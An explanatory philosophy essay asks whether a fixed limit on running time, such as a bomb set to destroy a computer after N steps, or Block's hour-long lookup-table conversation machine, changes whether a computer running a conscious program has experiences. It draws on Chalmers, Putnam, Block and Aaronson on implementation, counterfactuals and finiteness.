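# Can a time bomb change whether a computer is conscious? Consciousness and limits on computation

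## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose that running a certain program is enough to make a computer conscious, and that two identical computers run it on the same inputs. A bomb wired to one of them will destroy that computer after a fixed number of steps. Until then, the two computers do exactly the same thing. Does the bomb affect the wired computer's consciousness before it goes off?

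The set-up is artificial, but every real computer also stops at some point, because it breaks, loses power or someone switches it off. Every brain stops too, so a theory on which a finite limit on running time rules out consciousness implies that nobody is conscious. Physics may also impose a limit. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) cites cosmological reasons for thinking that no observable process involves more than roughly 10^122 bits of information.

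The philosopher David Chalmers raised this difficulty in passing in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He was discussing a machine that looks up each reply in a tree of stored answers, with a branch for every series of inputs it might receive. Any such tree in our world is finite, so the machine has no next step when it reaches the end of a branch. Chalmers thought it unclear whether this stops the machine from genuinely implementing the program whose behaviour it copies, and he asked whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off. He left the question unanswered and moved on to a different worry about the tree.

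### Consciousness as experience

"Consciousness" here means having experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a conscious system. Someone who bites into a lemon tastes something sour, while an acidity meter dipped into the juice measures its acidity but presumably tastes nothing.

The word "consciousness" has other uses. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish experience from access consciousness and self-consciousness. A system has access consciousness when it can use a piece of information to reason, report or act. It has self-consciousness when it is aware of itself as the subject of experience. Even if a computer could report on its own internal states in great detail, whether it has experience would still be an open question.

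### States, transitions and steps

A state is the full configuration of a machine at one step. A transition is the machine's move to its next state, given an input. A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push, so four rules describe it completely. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile. A push on an unlocked one lets a person through and locks it again. A push on a locked turnstile changes nothing, and neither does a coin in an unlocked one.

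A run is the actual sequence of states a machine passes through on one occasion. If every passenger this morning paid and then walked through, the turnstile's run was locked, unlocked, locked, unlocked and so on, and it never used two of its four rules.

The turnstile is a finite-state machine, which means it has a fixed, finite number of possible states. A laptop does too, though the number is enormous, because a memory of *b* bits can be in 2^*b* configurations. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) writes the rules of such a machine as (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that when the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O′.

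A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with no such ceiling. It has a finite table of rules, unlimited time, and a scanner that moves along an endless tape, reading, writing and erasing one symbol at a time. Nobody has built one. A personal computer can mimic any Turing machine only until it runs out of memory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out, and brains have finite memories too. Chalmers thinks a tape of 10^200 squares would be ample for anything cognitive scientists might want to simulate.

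A machine with finitely many states can still run for infinitely many steps. A turnstile has only two states, locked and unlocked, but one that never wore out could switch between them forever. A step limit, N, is the number of steps after which a machine stops or is destroyed. A bounded computation has a finite step limit, whatever sets that limit.

A limit on the number of steps can make an unsolvable problem solvable. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But the computer scientist John McCarthy noted that a program can always determine whether another program stops on a given input within *n* steps. It only has to run the other program for *n* steps and check. Whether a step limit can also make a conscious system unconscious is a separate question.

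### Functionalism, and an assumption

Functionalism is the view that whether a system is conscious depends on how its states relate to inputs, outputs and each other, not on what it is made of. Pain is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) describes it, in simplified form, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be rid of it and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of neural activity might play that role. If a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian could be in pain too.

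The word "tends" describes a disposition, which is a tendency or ability that a thing can have without showing it. A wine glass at the back of a cupboard is fragile even if it never breaks. The behaviourists, who came before the functionalists, hoped to analyse mental states as dispositions to behave. On their view, to be thirsty is to be disposed to drink when someone offers water. But a man may believe it will rain and have no disposition to take an umbrella, because he enjoys getting wet. Functionalists answer that the belief disposes him to take an umbrella if he has certain other mental states, such as a desire to stay dry.

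Functionalists therefore care about what goes on inside a system as well as how it behaves. Chalmers gives an example of two machines that work differently inside but that nobody could tell apart from the outside. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other outputs zeros while it works out at length whether the number is prime, then outputs zero whatever the answer.

Computational functionalism is the narrower view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. A functionalist can reject it by holding, for instance, that pain has to act on hormones and the body's self-regulation, and that processing data about hormones doesn't count as doing so. Chandaria and colleagues list three disputable claims that the computational version rests on: that the relevant workings of the brain are computable in principle, that a physically possible computer could carry out the computation,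 and that doing so would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Chalmers defends a version of this view, which he calls computational sufficiency. Part of his case is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local jobs. If the person's experience changed along the way, say from red to blue, they could not notice, because everything involved in noticing would work as before. Chalmers finds it absurd that experience could change so drastically without the person being able to notice. He concludes that experience depends on the pattern of causes and effects, which a program can capture. Others have rejected this conclusion for different reasons. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that computers could never match certain human abilities. John Searle argued that even a computer that did match them would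 not have a mind merely by running a program.

From here on, we assume for the sake of argument that some program could be conscious, meaning that a machine running it would have experiences. Readers who agree with Searle can treat the cases as a test of that assumption. If the assumption leads to an unbelievable conclusion when combined with modest claims about bombs and timers, that counts against it.

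### Implementation, and what would have happened

A program is an abstract set of rules. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a program it really runs. Most of the argument about the bomb depends on what this relation involves, and it is harder to define than it looks.

Under the obvious definition, a system runs a program if its physical states can be paired with the program's states so that they follow one another in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, showed that this definition rules out very little. A rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, so it passes through seven distinct one-minute stretches between 12:00 and 12:07. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between two states would. We can do the same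 for any program that takes no input. So if running the right program is enough for a mind, rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the basis of a theory of mind.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one run of the machine. To implement a program, a system must satisfy every rule in it, including rules that never come into play: if the system were in the state the rule specifies and received the specified input, it would go into the right next state. A statement about what would have happened had something been different is called a counterfactual. For example, "If someone had pushed without paying, the bar would have held" may be true of the turnstile on a morning when everybody paid. A system has counterfactual robustness when it would also have responded correctly to inputs that it did not receive.

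A film of the turnstile shows the same sequence of positions but lacks this robustness, since holding a coin up to the screen does nothing. Chalmers thinks a videotape of his life would not be a cognitive system for the same reason, because it can go only one way. These counterfactuals differ from the actual causal relations in a run, which are the causes and effects that did occur, such as this coin releasing the bar at 8:15. Much of the disagreement over limited machines is about whether experience depends only on actual causal relations or also on counterfactuals.

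Requiring the right counterfactuals doesn't rule out every unwanted case. Chalmers showed that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets this requirement for every finite-state machine without input. He therefore required input, and also states made up of many parts that can vary independently. A machine with a thousand parts and ten possible values for each has 10^1000 possible states, and each must lead to the correct next state. Very few physical systems will meet these conditions, and a rock is very unlikely to.

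Rescorla (2016) defines implementation differently in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*. On his account, a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions specify. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) addresses the old worry that the labels for a system's states can be chosen freely. It concludes that any computational property relevant to consciousness must come from the system's own organisation, regardless of how an observer interprets it.

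Chalmers and Rescorla both use the word "reliably" in their definitions, but neither makes clear how long the reliability has to last. Chalmers speaks of implementing a program "in a given time-period", and he leaves open whether to set aside extraordinary circumstances in the surroundings. His clock-and-dial argument has a problem at the final tick, when the program requires a next state and the clock may not have one. He solves this by supposing a clock with infinitely many states, but that solution isn't available for a computer with a bomb attached.

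### Three things that "bounded" can mean

Suppose the transit authority wants a turnstile that stops working after ten inputs, counting both coins and pushes. It could get one in at least three ways.

A demolition crew can flatten an ordinary turnstile after the tenth input. The crew is an outside event that stops the machine. The turnstile still has its two states and four rules, and it will keep working if the crew doesn't come.

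It can fit a counter that jams the bar for good after the tenth input. The limit is then part of the program, so someone would have to change the rules to get an eleventh response. The machine's state has to include the count as well as the bar's position, which makes up to twenty working states and a jammed one, instead of the original two.

Or it can replace the mechanism with an attendant who has a printed list of every possible sequence of up to ten coins and pushes, with the correct response beside each. This list of 2,046 rows is a lookup table, which stores the output for every possible history of inputs up to some length. Programmers also use lookup tables for simpler tasks. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of multiplying two numbers between 1 and 100, where a program can either do the multiplication each time or look up the answer among 10,000 stored ones. The attendant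 can't respond to an eleventh input because the list has no row for it. No crew or counter has stopped him, so there is no obstacle to remove.

All three arrangements let the same people through for the first ten inputs. They differ in their internal states and in what would have to change for them to continue past the tenth. In the cases that follow, one of these differences can occur without the other. One kind of limit may therefore matter to a theory of consciousness when another does not.

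Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about humans. A person will think only finitely many thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that this reflects our limited lifespan and memory, not a psychological law about which thoughts a human can have. They objected to Putnam's early functionalism partly because it attributed the limit to the number of states in the mind's program.

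The line between an outside event and a counter is not always sharp, because it depends on where the machine ends. When Chalmers discusses people who cannot see, hear or move, he draws the system's boundary further in by counting stimulation of the optic nerve or visual cortex as their input, instead of light reaching the eye. An engineer could do something similar with the bomb. If its timer sits across the room, an outside event will stop the computer, but if she bolts the timer inside the case and counts it as part of the computer, the computer has a counter.

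## Two identical computers, one with a bomb set for a fixed step

The bomb in this case runs on its own clock. The clock advances each time the two computers take a step, and it sets off the explosive straight after step N. Until then nothing passes from the clock to the wired computer, so the program cannot read the count. One argument that the bomb makes no difference in the meantime goes as follows:

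1. Up to the end of step N, the plain computer and the wired computer pass through the same states by the same transitions.
2. What a system experiences during a stretch of steps depends only on what happens in the system up to the end of that stretch.
3. So the two computers have the same experiences, if they have any, during every stretch that ends by step N.
4. This reasoning works for any finite N.
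5. So no theory should make consciousness depend on the absence of a finite step limit.

The argument doesn't show that either computer is conscious. If N is 3, presumably neither has had time to experience anything, and the two are still alike. A theory can therefore require a minimum number of steps, but if the argument works, it can't require that the steps could go on forever.

Premise 1 is true by design. Premise 2 is partly common sense, since how a lemon tastes to someone at noon doesn't seem to depend on whether a bus hits them at one o'clock. But "what happens in the system" is ambiguous. It could mean only the actual causal relations in the run, in which case the two computers are plainly alike. Or it could also include what the system would have done with other inputs, in which case we must work out which counterfactuals the bomb changes.

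Some bombs change what a computer would have done in a great many other situations. In the blog post *Computation*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) imagines an observer who watches a computer work out ten thousand digits of π and will blow it up if its physical state departs at all from a detailed plan. The state never departs from the plan, but if something had been slightly different, the computer would have exploded instead of carrying on correctly. Pruss thinks it may be fine to say that the observer's presence destroys the computation. He regards this as a purely verbal matter, unless consciousness depends on computation. A bomb on a fixed clock, by contrast, will go off after step N whatever the inputs are and whatever the computer does.

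### A burglar alarm that lasts four steps

A very simple machine is enough to show which counterfactuals survive. Take a burglar alarm that checks a motion sensor once per step and gets one bit of input, 1 for movement and 0 for none. It has three states, Quiet, Warned and Ringing, and it starts in Quiet. Six rules describe it completely:

| Current state | Next state if input is 0 | Next state if input is 1 |
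|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | Warned |
| Warned | Quiet | Ringing |
| Ringing | Warned | Ringing |

Suppose the first four inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. The alarm goes from Quiet to Warned, then to Ringing, back to Warned and back to Ringing. This run uses three of the six rules.

An identical alarm with a bomb beside it, set to a limit of four steps, goes through the same run when given the same inputs. The wired alarm would also have responded correctly to a different input at any of the four steps. With no movement at step 1 it would have stayed in Quiet, and with no movement at step 2 it would have gone back to Quiet. With movement at step 3 it would have stayed in Ringing, and with no movement at step 4 it would have gone to Quiet. The bomb also doesn't affect what the alarm would have done from a different state. All six rules hold at each of the four steps, which gives 24 statements about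 what the alarm does or would do in a single step. The same 24 are true of the alarm without a bomb.

The two alarms differ only in counterfactuals that reach past step 4. Consider the statement "If there had been no movement at step 4 and movement at step 5, the alarm would now be in Warned." This is true of the plain alarm and false of the wired one, which the bomb would have destroyed. The wired alarm supports counterfactuals that cover up to four steps at step 1, three at step 2, and only one at step 4. In general, at step *t* they can cover at most N − *t* + 1 steps.

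We can use this formula to work out when a theory could begin to treat the two computers differently. Suppose they take a billion steps a second and the bomb will go off after an hour, so that N is 3.6 trillion. If a theory requires a conscious system to have the right counterfactuals for one second ahead, the computers are alike in that respect until the final second. If it requires ten minutes, they are alike until the final ten minutes. Only a theory that requires the right counterfactuals for an unlimited time ahead can distinguish them from the start.

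A theory with a one-second requirement implies that the wired computer loses its experience a second before the explosion, while its states and its reports about itself continue exactly as before. Chalmers found changes of this kind absurd when he imagined a surgeon replacing neurons with chips. Someone who doesn't find them absurd still has to explain why the requirement is one second instead of two.

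### What the limit does change

As a whole, the wired alarm computes a different function from the plain one. Each function pairs every possible history of inputs with the correct output, here whether the bell rings. The plain alarm's function covers infinitely many histories, assuming the alarm never wears out. The wired alarm's function, with its limit of four steps, covers only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30, which would fit on a sheet of paper.

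A limit on how long a process runs can matter a great deal in the theory of computation. In a 2022 post, Pruss imagines tossing a fair coin every day forever and recording a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. Almost certainly, no Turing machine can compute the resulting function, because there are far more infinite sequences of tosses than there are Turing machines. But Pruss will die, so he can learn only the first 30,000 values or so, and a Turing machine can reproduce any finite list by looking up the entries. He concludes that the thesis that Turing machines can compute whatever is physically computable becomes trivial if we insist on real lifespans. To make it interesting, we have to idealise by supposing that the process could go on.

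A step limit also lets us use McCarthy's method of running a copy for N steps to find out whether the wired computer would stop by itself before the bomb goes off. The plain computer has no step limit, but its memory is finite. If it has *b* bits of memory and receives no further input, it must stop or repeat a state within 2^*b* steps, and if it repeats a state it will loop forever. So in principle we could also find out whether the plain computer ever stops, although 2^*b* steps would take far longer than the age of the universe.

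Time limits have a similar effect on the problem of detecting consciousness. In *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, Alexander Hertel (2024) asks whether one program could inspect another and determine without error whether it is conscious on a given input. He assumes that some computations produce consciousness and others don't, whatever machine carries them out. He proves that, with no time limit, no detector can succeed unless it is itself capable of consciousness. His proof constructs a program that runs the detector on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts, stopping if the answer is "yes" and running a conscious routine if the answer is "no".

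Hertel shows that a detector can determine whether a program is conscious within its first *n* steps, on two further assumptions. Consciousness must obey physical laws, and a simulation must be able to register when those laws come into play. The detector simulates the program for *n* steps and checks. If the detector must finish a certain number of steps sooner and can't be conscious itself, the task becomes impossible again.

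We learn little about consciousness in particular from the impossibility proofs because, as Hertel notes, they work for almost any property that some programs have and others lack. His definition of the time-limited problem is more relevant to the bomb. He asks whether a program is conscious at any point in a run of *n* steps, and he assumes something like premise 2 when he treats this as having a definite answer, whatever the program would do at step *n* + 1.

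Strictly speaking, the wired alarm implements a different program from the plain one. If we include the bomb, the alarm's state has to include the step count, as with the turnstile that jams. The alarm can reach twelve combinations of step count and original state, and a thirteenth state represents the wreckage. The rule "Quiet with input 0 leads to Quiet" now has an exception, because after step 4, Quiet with input 0 leads to the wreckage.

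But a machine can run more than one program at a time. If we ignore the step count, the wired alarm obeys all six of the original rules from step 1 to step 4, so during that period it runs both the original program and the thirteen-state program. A computational functionalist who accepts that a system can implement a program "in a given time-period", as Chalmers puts it, can say that the wired computer runs the conscious program until the explosion. Only someone who thinks that a system must obey a program's rules at all times to implement it has to deny this, and no physical machine would meet that standard.

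### Whether the bomb is irrelevant

So far the comparison has left out the bomb itself. The wired computer differs physically from the other in having a ticking clock and a canister of explosive next to it. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, an essay about a different bomb, points out that we can't tell just by thinking about it that consciousness depends only on internal factors, because we can conceive of any internal state occurring with or without consciousness. So the claim that the bomb is irrelevant because it is outside the computer needs an argument.

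Suppose the plain computer also has a clock and a canister, but its canister is filled with sand. Until step N, both clocks tick and neither canister does anything. If the step limit affects the wired computer's experience before then, that experience depends on the contents of a sealed canister that has not yet affected the computer. A theory could allow this, but it would need to explain how the contents matter. Heat from the clock or a leak from the canister would be a different kind of influence, because it could change the computer's states, which would make premise 1 false.

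In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) considers a newly formed molecule-for-molecule replica of a brain. He thinks it would support the same conscious states as the original, even though it has none of the original's history. If so, experience depends on what is going on in the system now. Premise 2 is weaker because it allows the past to matter and excludes only the future, so people who disagree with Maudlin about the replica can still accept the premise.

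*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) distinguishes two principles. Under physical supervenience, two machines that pass through the same states must have the same experience, so the two computers must have the same experience before step N. Under computational supervenience, two programs must produce the same experience if they also match in their counterfactuals. The wired computer and the plain one don't match in all their counterfactuals, so this principle doesn't settle whether their experiences differ. The paper's most trivial example of different programs performing the same computation is programs that take identical steps up to some time and then diverge, as these two computers do.

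Someone who thinks counterfactuals matter could also require that the parts responsible for them be active during the run. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes such a condition. In its example, the part that supports the counterfactuals is a register that the machine reads and writes at every step, so it helps produce the machine's present state. The bomb does not meet this condition before step N because, although its clock is running, the computer never reads it.

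A counter inside the program might pass, since the program has to check at every step whether it has reached the limit. Two computers that stop at the same step could therefore get different verdicts, depending on whether the program does the counting. But a check that only lets the program continue adds at most a small amount of activity, and it's hard to see why that should take away an experience the program would otherwise produce.

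The meaning of "up to the end of that stretch" is also open to question. In a 2020 post, Pruss imagines a machine of perfectly rigid, frictionless gears that performs every computation in a person's life with a single turn of a crank. The gears all move at once, though the positions of some explain the positions of others. If such a machine could be conscious, the order of its experiences would not match any order in clock time.

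For this reason, premise 2 makes more sense in terms of steps than seconds, where a later step is one that depends on earlier ones. Nobody could blow up the gear machine halfway through, because it has no halfway point in time, but an engineer could limit it by leaving out the gears for every step after N. The premise would then imply that leaving out those gears doesn't change the experiences that the remaining gears produce.

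### Functionalists who count the whole function

A functionalist who ties consciousness to the whole function a system computes can better resist the argument. The 2026 paper on simulated consciousness describes a view like this, called Boundary Canonical Functionalism. On this view, two systems are equivalent if they have the same complete boundary profile, roughly the full pattern of inputs and outputs at the system's edge. It doesn't matter whether the mechanism inside is a network or a huge table. The plain computer and the wired computer have different profiles because only the plain one can respond to input N + 1. So this functionalist must say that the two machines differ from the first step.

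It doesn't follow that the wired computer is unconscious. Two people respond differently to almost everything and both are conscious, so many different functions must be sufficient for consciousness. To rule out the wired computer, the functionalist has to add that no function with a finite limit is sufficient.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives a reason why someone might add this. Turning 3 × 3 into 9 once isn't enough to count as multiplying. A system has to give the right answer for all inputs, every time. A calculator that will blow up after its next calculation can't do that, but neither can an ordinary pocket calculator, since it runs out of digits. We still say the pocket calculator multiplies, because we overlook limits of this kind when we decide what a machine is computing.

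The same paper points out that what a system computes depends on counterfactuals, while consciousness seems not to, and that two systems can compute different things while actually doing the same thing. If that is right, a functionalist could agree that the two computers run different programs but deny that this affects their experience. The functionalist would then have to give up the claim that consciousness depends on the whole program.

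Hertel gives a more direct reason to separate consciousness from the function. On his assumptions, anyone could make an unconscious program conscious without changing its answers, by adding a conscious routine at the start that ignores the input. A functionalist who counts timing as part of the function can reply that the extra routine delays every answer.

Another possibility is that consciousness belongs to a computation's output. The online essay *The conscious tape* contrasts this idea with the idea that consciousness is the process of computing. If only the output matters, the essay suggests, we could write it on a tape and would have to say that the tape is conscious. Even this strange conclusion doesn't distinguish the two computers, because the wired computer's tape is the same as the first part of the plain computer's tape. The computers would differ in consciousness only if the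 output had to be finished. A bomb that went off one step before the end would then cancel the experience in all the earlier steps, so a later event would determine whether an earlier experience had occurred.

Functionalism's critics have not usually relied on a time limit. Ned Block imagined the people of China, linked by radio, doing the work of the neurons in one brain. In *The China Brain*, an extract from his discussion, he says that the system could be functionally equivalent to a person "for a short time, say an hour". He meant the case as a problem for functionalists, who seem committed to saying that the system has a mind. If equivalence required unlimited time, they could simply have answered that an hour isn't long enough.

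### Aaronson's count of possible lives

A functionalist who says that only an infinite function is enough has a larger problem. Aaronson (1998), in *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, argues that no human life meets this requirement. He starts with a computer that has N bits of memory (N here is not the step limit) and therefore at most 2^N possible states. If it can make at most M transitions before it breaks down, it goes through at most M states in sequence, with at most 2^N possibilities for each. That gives at most (2^N)^M, or 2^(MN), possible histories. Aaronson sets M at 10^45, which he says is many more transitions than the computer could make before the universe collapses or decays.

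The count is deliberately crude, since the argument only requires the number to be finite. The burglar alarm needs two bits to store its three states, so with a limit of four transitions the formula allows 2^(4×2) = 256 histories. But only 16 are possible, one for each sequence of four inputs, because the rules determine everything else.

Aaronson then applies the same reasoning to people. At each moment a brain can receive one of A possible inputs from the senses and produce one of B possible outputs to the muscles, giving AB combinations. If there are K moments in a second and nobody lives longer than T seconds, a life contains at most KT moments, so there are at most (AB)^(KT) possible human lives. Neurons fire at most about once a millisecond, so K is probably below 1,000, but to be safe he uses 10^1000 for both K and T. He says the result would hold even if people had immaterial souls,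 since a soul would still have a finite number of choices to make.

The number of possible human lives is no closer to infinity than 2 or 17, because every whole number has infinitely many larger ones. Aaronson uses the name "fallacy of the virtually infinite" for treating such large numbers as if they were infinite, which would let a human life qualify for consciousness when a computer with an hour to run does not. A functionalist can still say that an hour is too short, but the requirement is then a minimum length, which the argument about the bomb allows for.

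The functionalist could instead say, much as Block and Fodor did about human thoughts, that death merely interrupts an ability that the brain has. This is a reasonable way to describe brains, but it applies equally well to the wired computer. If we ignore the bomb as we ignore death, the two computers compute the same function. To conclude that people are conscious and the wired computer is not, we would have to count the bomb as part of the computer but not ageing as part of the body, even though ageing happens inside the body and the bomb could be on the other side of the room.

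Aaronson's count rules out infinity as a requirement for consciousness, but it doesn't establish what consciousness does require or show that any computer is conscious. He was arguing against Roger Penrose, who believed that no computer could properly simulate the physical processes behind awareness. Aaronson replied that a finite-state machine can simulate a mind with a bounded number of inputs and outputs. He accepted that this was compatible both with the view that the right computation produces awareness and with the opposite view, that a computer could simulate everything a person does without being aware of anything.

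In 2001 Aaronson added a note to the essay saying that he must have been in a "finitistic mood" when he wrote it and didn't know how much of it he still agreed with. The note doesn't say which parts he had in mind. The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether he still agrees with the essay, and in 2011 he used a similar bound, supposing that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them had enough evidence to conclude that the other was conscious. His broader claims, such as that being conscious ultimately means selecting one element from a finite set, are easier to doubt, but the case against the functionalist requires only that human lives are finite.

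*The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* (2002) claims that a conscious computer's program can generate only a finite sequence of conscious moments. An infinite sequence would give the computer more than any finite amount of information, which the paper treats as a contradiction. But the paper also describes a simple way to remove this limit: the program can clear the computer's memory when it reaches the end, start again, and repeat this forever. The paper accepts that if the original program produces consciousness, the repeating version should too.

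This is the bomb case in reverse. The repeating program runs exactly the same steps as the original until the first restart. If consciousness required a limit, adding the restart instruction would take away all the experiences in the first pass, before the computer had carried out the instruction. Premise 2 rules this out for the same reason it rules out an effect from the bomb.

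## A machine that looks up its replies and lasts one hour

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a lookup table that could hold a conversation for an hour. Even if a computer with an hour to run can be conscious, it doesn't follow that this table can be too. The table stops because it runs out of replies, whereas the bomb limits the computer without changing its program.

Block was arguing against a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The definition grew out of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block set out to describe a machine that had this capacity but no intelligence.

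### How the machine works

Block starts with every string of sentences that a human typist could type within an hour. The number of strings is finite because English has finitely many words and typing speed is limited. His imaginary programmers keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. A reply can be nonsense if the judge has just asked for nonsense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

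They record these strings on tape, and a very simple machine uses them to reply to the judge. Suppose the judge types "Is it raining?" The machine finds all the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps "I can't see a window." The judge types "Then guess." The machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

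In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening sentence, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on. The machine only has to keep its place in the tree. The tree saves a lot of tape because conversations that begin the same way share a branch, but Block thinks it doesn't make the machine any more intelligent.

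Although its table was written in advance, the machine can answer questions about earlier parts of the conversation, because it looks up the whole conversation so far and not just the latest sentence. One reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* objected that if the judge says during the conversation that x is 4, the table will have no way to answer a later question about x. But the judge's statement is part of the text the machine looks up from then on, so later replies can depend on it.

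McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea to a passing remark by John McCarthy in 1956. McDermott adds that the table has to store a time for every keystroke, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judges also can't be allowed to compare notes, because they might notice that one table produced all their conversations.

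The machine is possible in principle only because the conversation has a maximum length. With no maximum, there would be infinitely many possible conversations, and no finite list could include them all. Block says that programmers could prepare for any length fixed in advance, not just an hour. Nobody could make such a long list in practice, but his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

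### Intelligence and experience

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason. His arguments are about thinking, though he remarks in a footnote that the machine has no mental states, which would presumably rule out experiences as well.

One of those arguments is that the machine's cleverness comes from its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's excellent moves are no evidence of his intelligence. But he is conscious, and he may well be nervous that somebody will notice the copying. So we can't conclude that a system has no experiences just because its clever behaviour comes from somewhere else.

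Block's main reason is that what happens inside the machine is too simple. He thinks thought requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, though he admits he can't say much more. Experience may require richness too, but perhaps not the same kind or amount, since a newborn baby presumably feels pain without doing much reasoning.

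Having a capacity is also different from having an experience. A person under general anaesthetic keeps the capacity to converse, in Block's sense, because they could converse again once the drug wore off, but they presumably have no experiences in the meantime. It makes sense to ask how long a conversation someone has the capacity to hold, but it's less clear why the answer should affect what they are experiencing now.

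The general form of the argument does apply to consciousness. If the table has no experiences, neither giving sensible replies nor having the capacity to give them is enough for consciousness. Most functionalists can accept this. Block's replies about the time limit also apply, because they rely on facts about human death and memory.

### Whether the time limit disqualifies the machine

Block considers the objection (his Objection 7) that the machine passes only because the programmers know how long the test will be. If the length were random, the machine might run out of replies. Block answers that people would also fail a long enough test. Even if they had twelve hours between question and answer to eat and sleep, few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. So if intelligence required the capacity to pass a test of any length,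 no human would be intelligent.

Medicine might one day remove the upper limit on human life, but people would still die in accidents. In Block's example, the molecules in the two halves of someone's body happen to move in opposite directions and tear the person in two. The probability of escaping such accidents forever is zero. He therefore imagines a world in which people put off death as long as physically possible, and considers their "half-life", the age by which half of them have died. Programmers could write enough conversation for a machine to last until that age. If the machines were no more prone to accidents than people, the median machine would last as long as the median person.

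Objection 7a relies on an idealisation. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that the mechanisms we use to understand language can handle sentences of any length. In practice we fail with very long sentences because we get bored or distracted, run out of memory, or die. If we ignore these obstacles, we can presumably pass a conversation test of any length, but the table still can't.

Block agrees, but he thinks the objector has conceded the argument. To state the idealisation, we have to separate the mechanisms for language from those for memory, motivation and emotion, and then say what the language mechanisms would do if they had unlimited memory, the person wanted to keep answering, and no emotion made them stop. A behaviourist can't define intelligence this way, because the definition refers to what goes on inside the person. Block adds that the separation may not be possible. If memory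 and language are too closely bound together, it may make no sense to talk of giving the language mechanisms unlimited memory.

Objection 7b is meant to avoid inner mechanisms by ignoring only deaths that aren't accidental. Suppose the half-life in that world is a thousand years and accidents happen at a constant rate. The people and the tables then have the same median lifespan, but only the tables have a maximum. Every table will have stopped by year one thousand, while a quarter of the people will still be talking after two thousand years and about one in a thousand after ten thousand.

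Block replies that how long we can go on talking depends on more than how long we live. We may have no way of erasing long-term memories, in which case our memories will eventually fill up and we will lose the ability to hold a normal conversation. Beings who became senile within two hundred years for this reason could still be intelligent beforehand. The behaviourist could add an erasing mechanism to the definition, but the definition would then refer to inner mechanisms again.

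Even people who could erase memories would have finite memories, and Block suggests that a table could exploit this limit. Suppose nobody can remember more than two hundred years of conversation. Very inventive programmers might write conversations that loop back to the start after a thousand years, so the machine could keep talking forever. A being with a much better memory would find the machine intolerably repetitive, but would also find us repetitive.

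Finally, Block imagines programmers who keep adding to the strings while the machine runs, reusing tape that has already gone past. They never see the judge's questions, so he thinks the machine is still the one responding. It is logically possible for the new strings to appear by chance, without any programmers. He concludes that even the capacity to go on forever doesn't guarantee intelligence.

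### An ability and what interrupts it

Functionalists, unlike behaviourists, can use the idealisation in Objection 7a, because they already talk about inner mechanisms. They can say that death interrupts an ability the brain has, and that the bomb does the same to the wired computer. But the table has no such ability. Even if nothing could damage it, it would have no replies after the hour ends unless someone wrote more of it.

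The wired computer and the table do differ in this way, but it doesn't follow that consciousness requires an unlimited ability. The beings whose memories fill up have an internal limit that would remain even without accidents or disease, yet nobody would conclude that one of them felt nothing when it burned its hand at forty.

Being able to continue without limit doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness either. If the hour-long table has no experiences, it's hard to believe it would gain any if the programmers joined the ends of its conversations into loops. A step limit and a lookup table don't have to go together, since the looping machine is a table with no step limit and the wired computer has a step limit but isn't a table. So if Block's machine has no experiences, the reason must be how it produces each reply, and its one-hour limit is at most a clue to that.

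### From the program to the table

We can now see what is wrong with the following argument:

1. A computer that runs a certain program is conscious.
2. So a computer that runs the program with a limit of one hour is conscious during that hour.
3. A table can give all the same replies during the hour.
4. So the table is conscious.

Caledonian, a commenter on *GAZP vs. GLUT*, argued more briefly that a large enough table can replace any process, so anyone who accepts that a process can be conscious must accept that a table can be.

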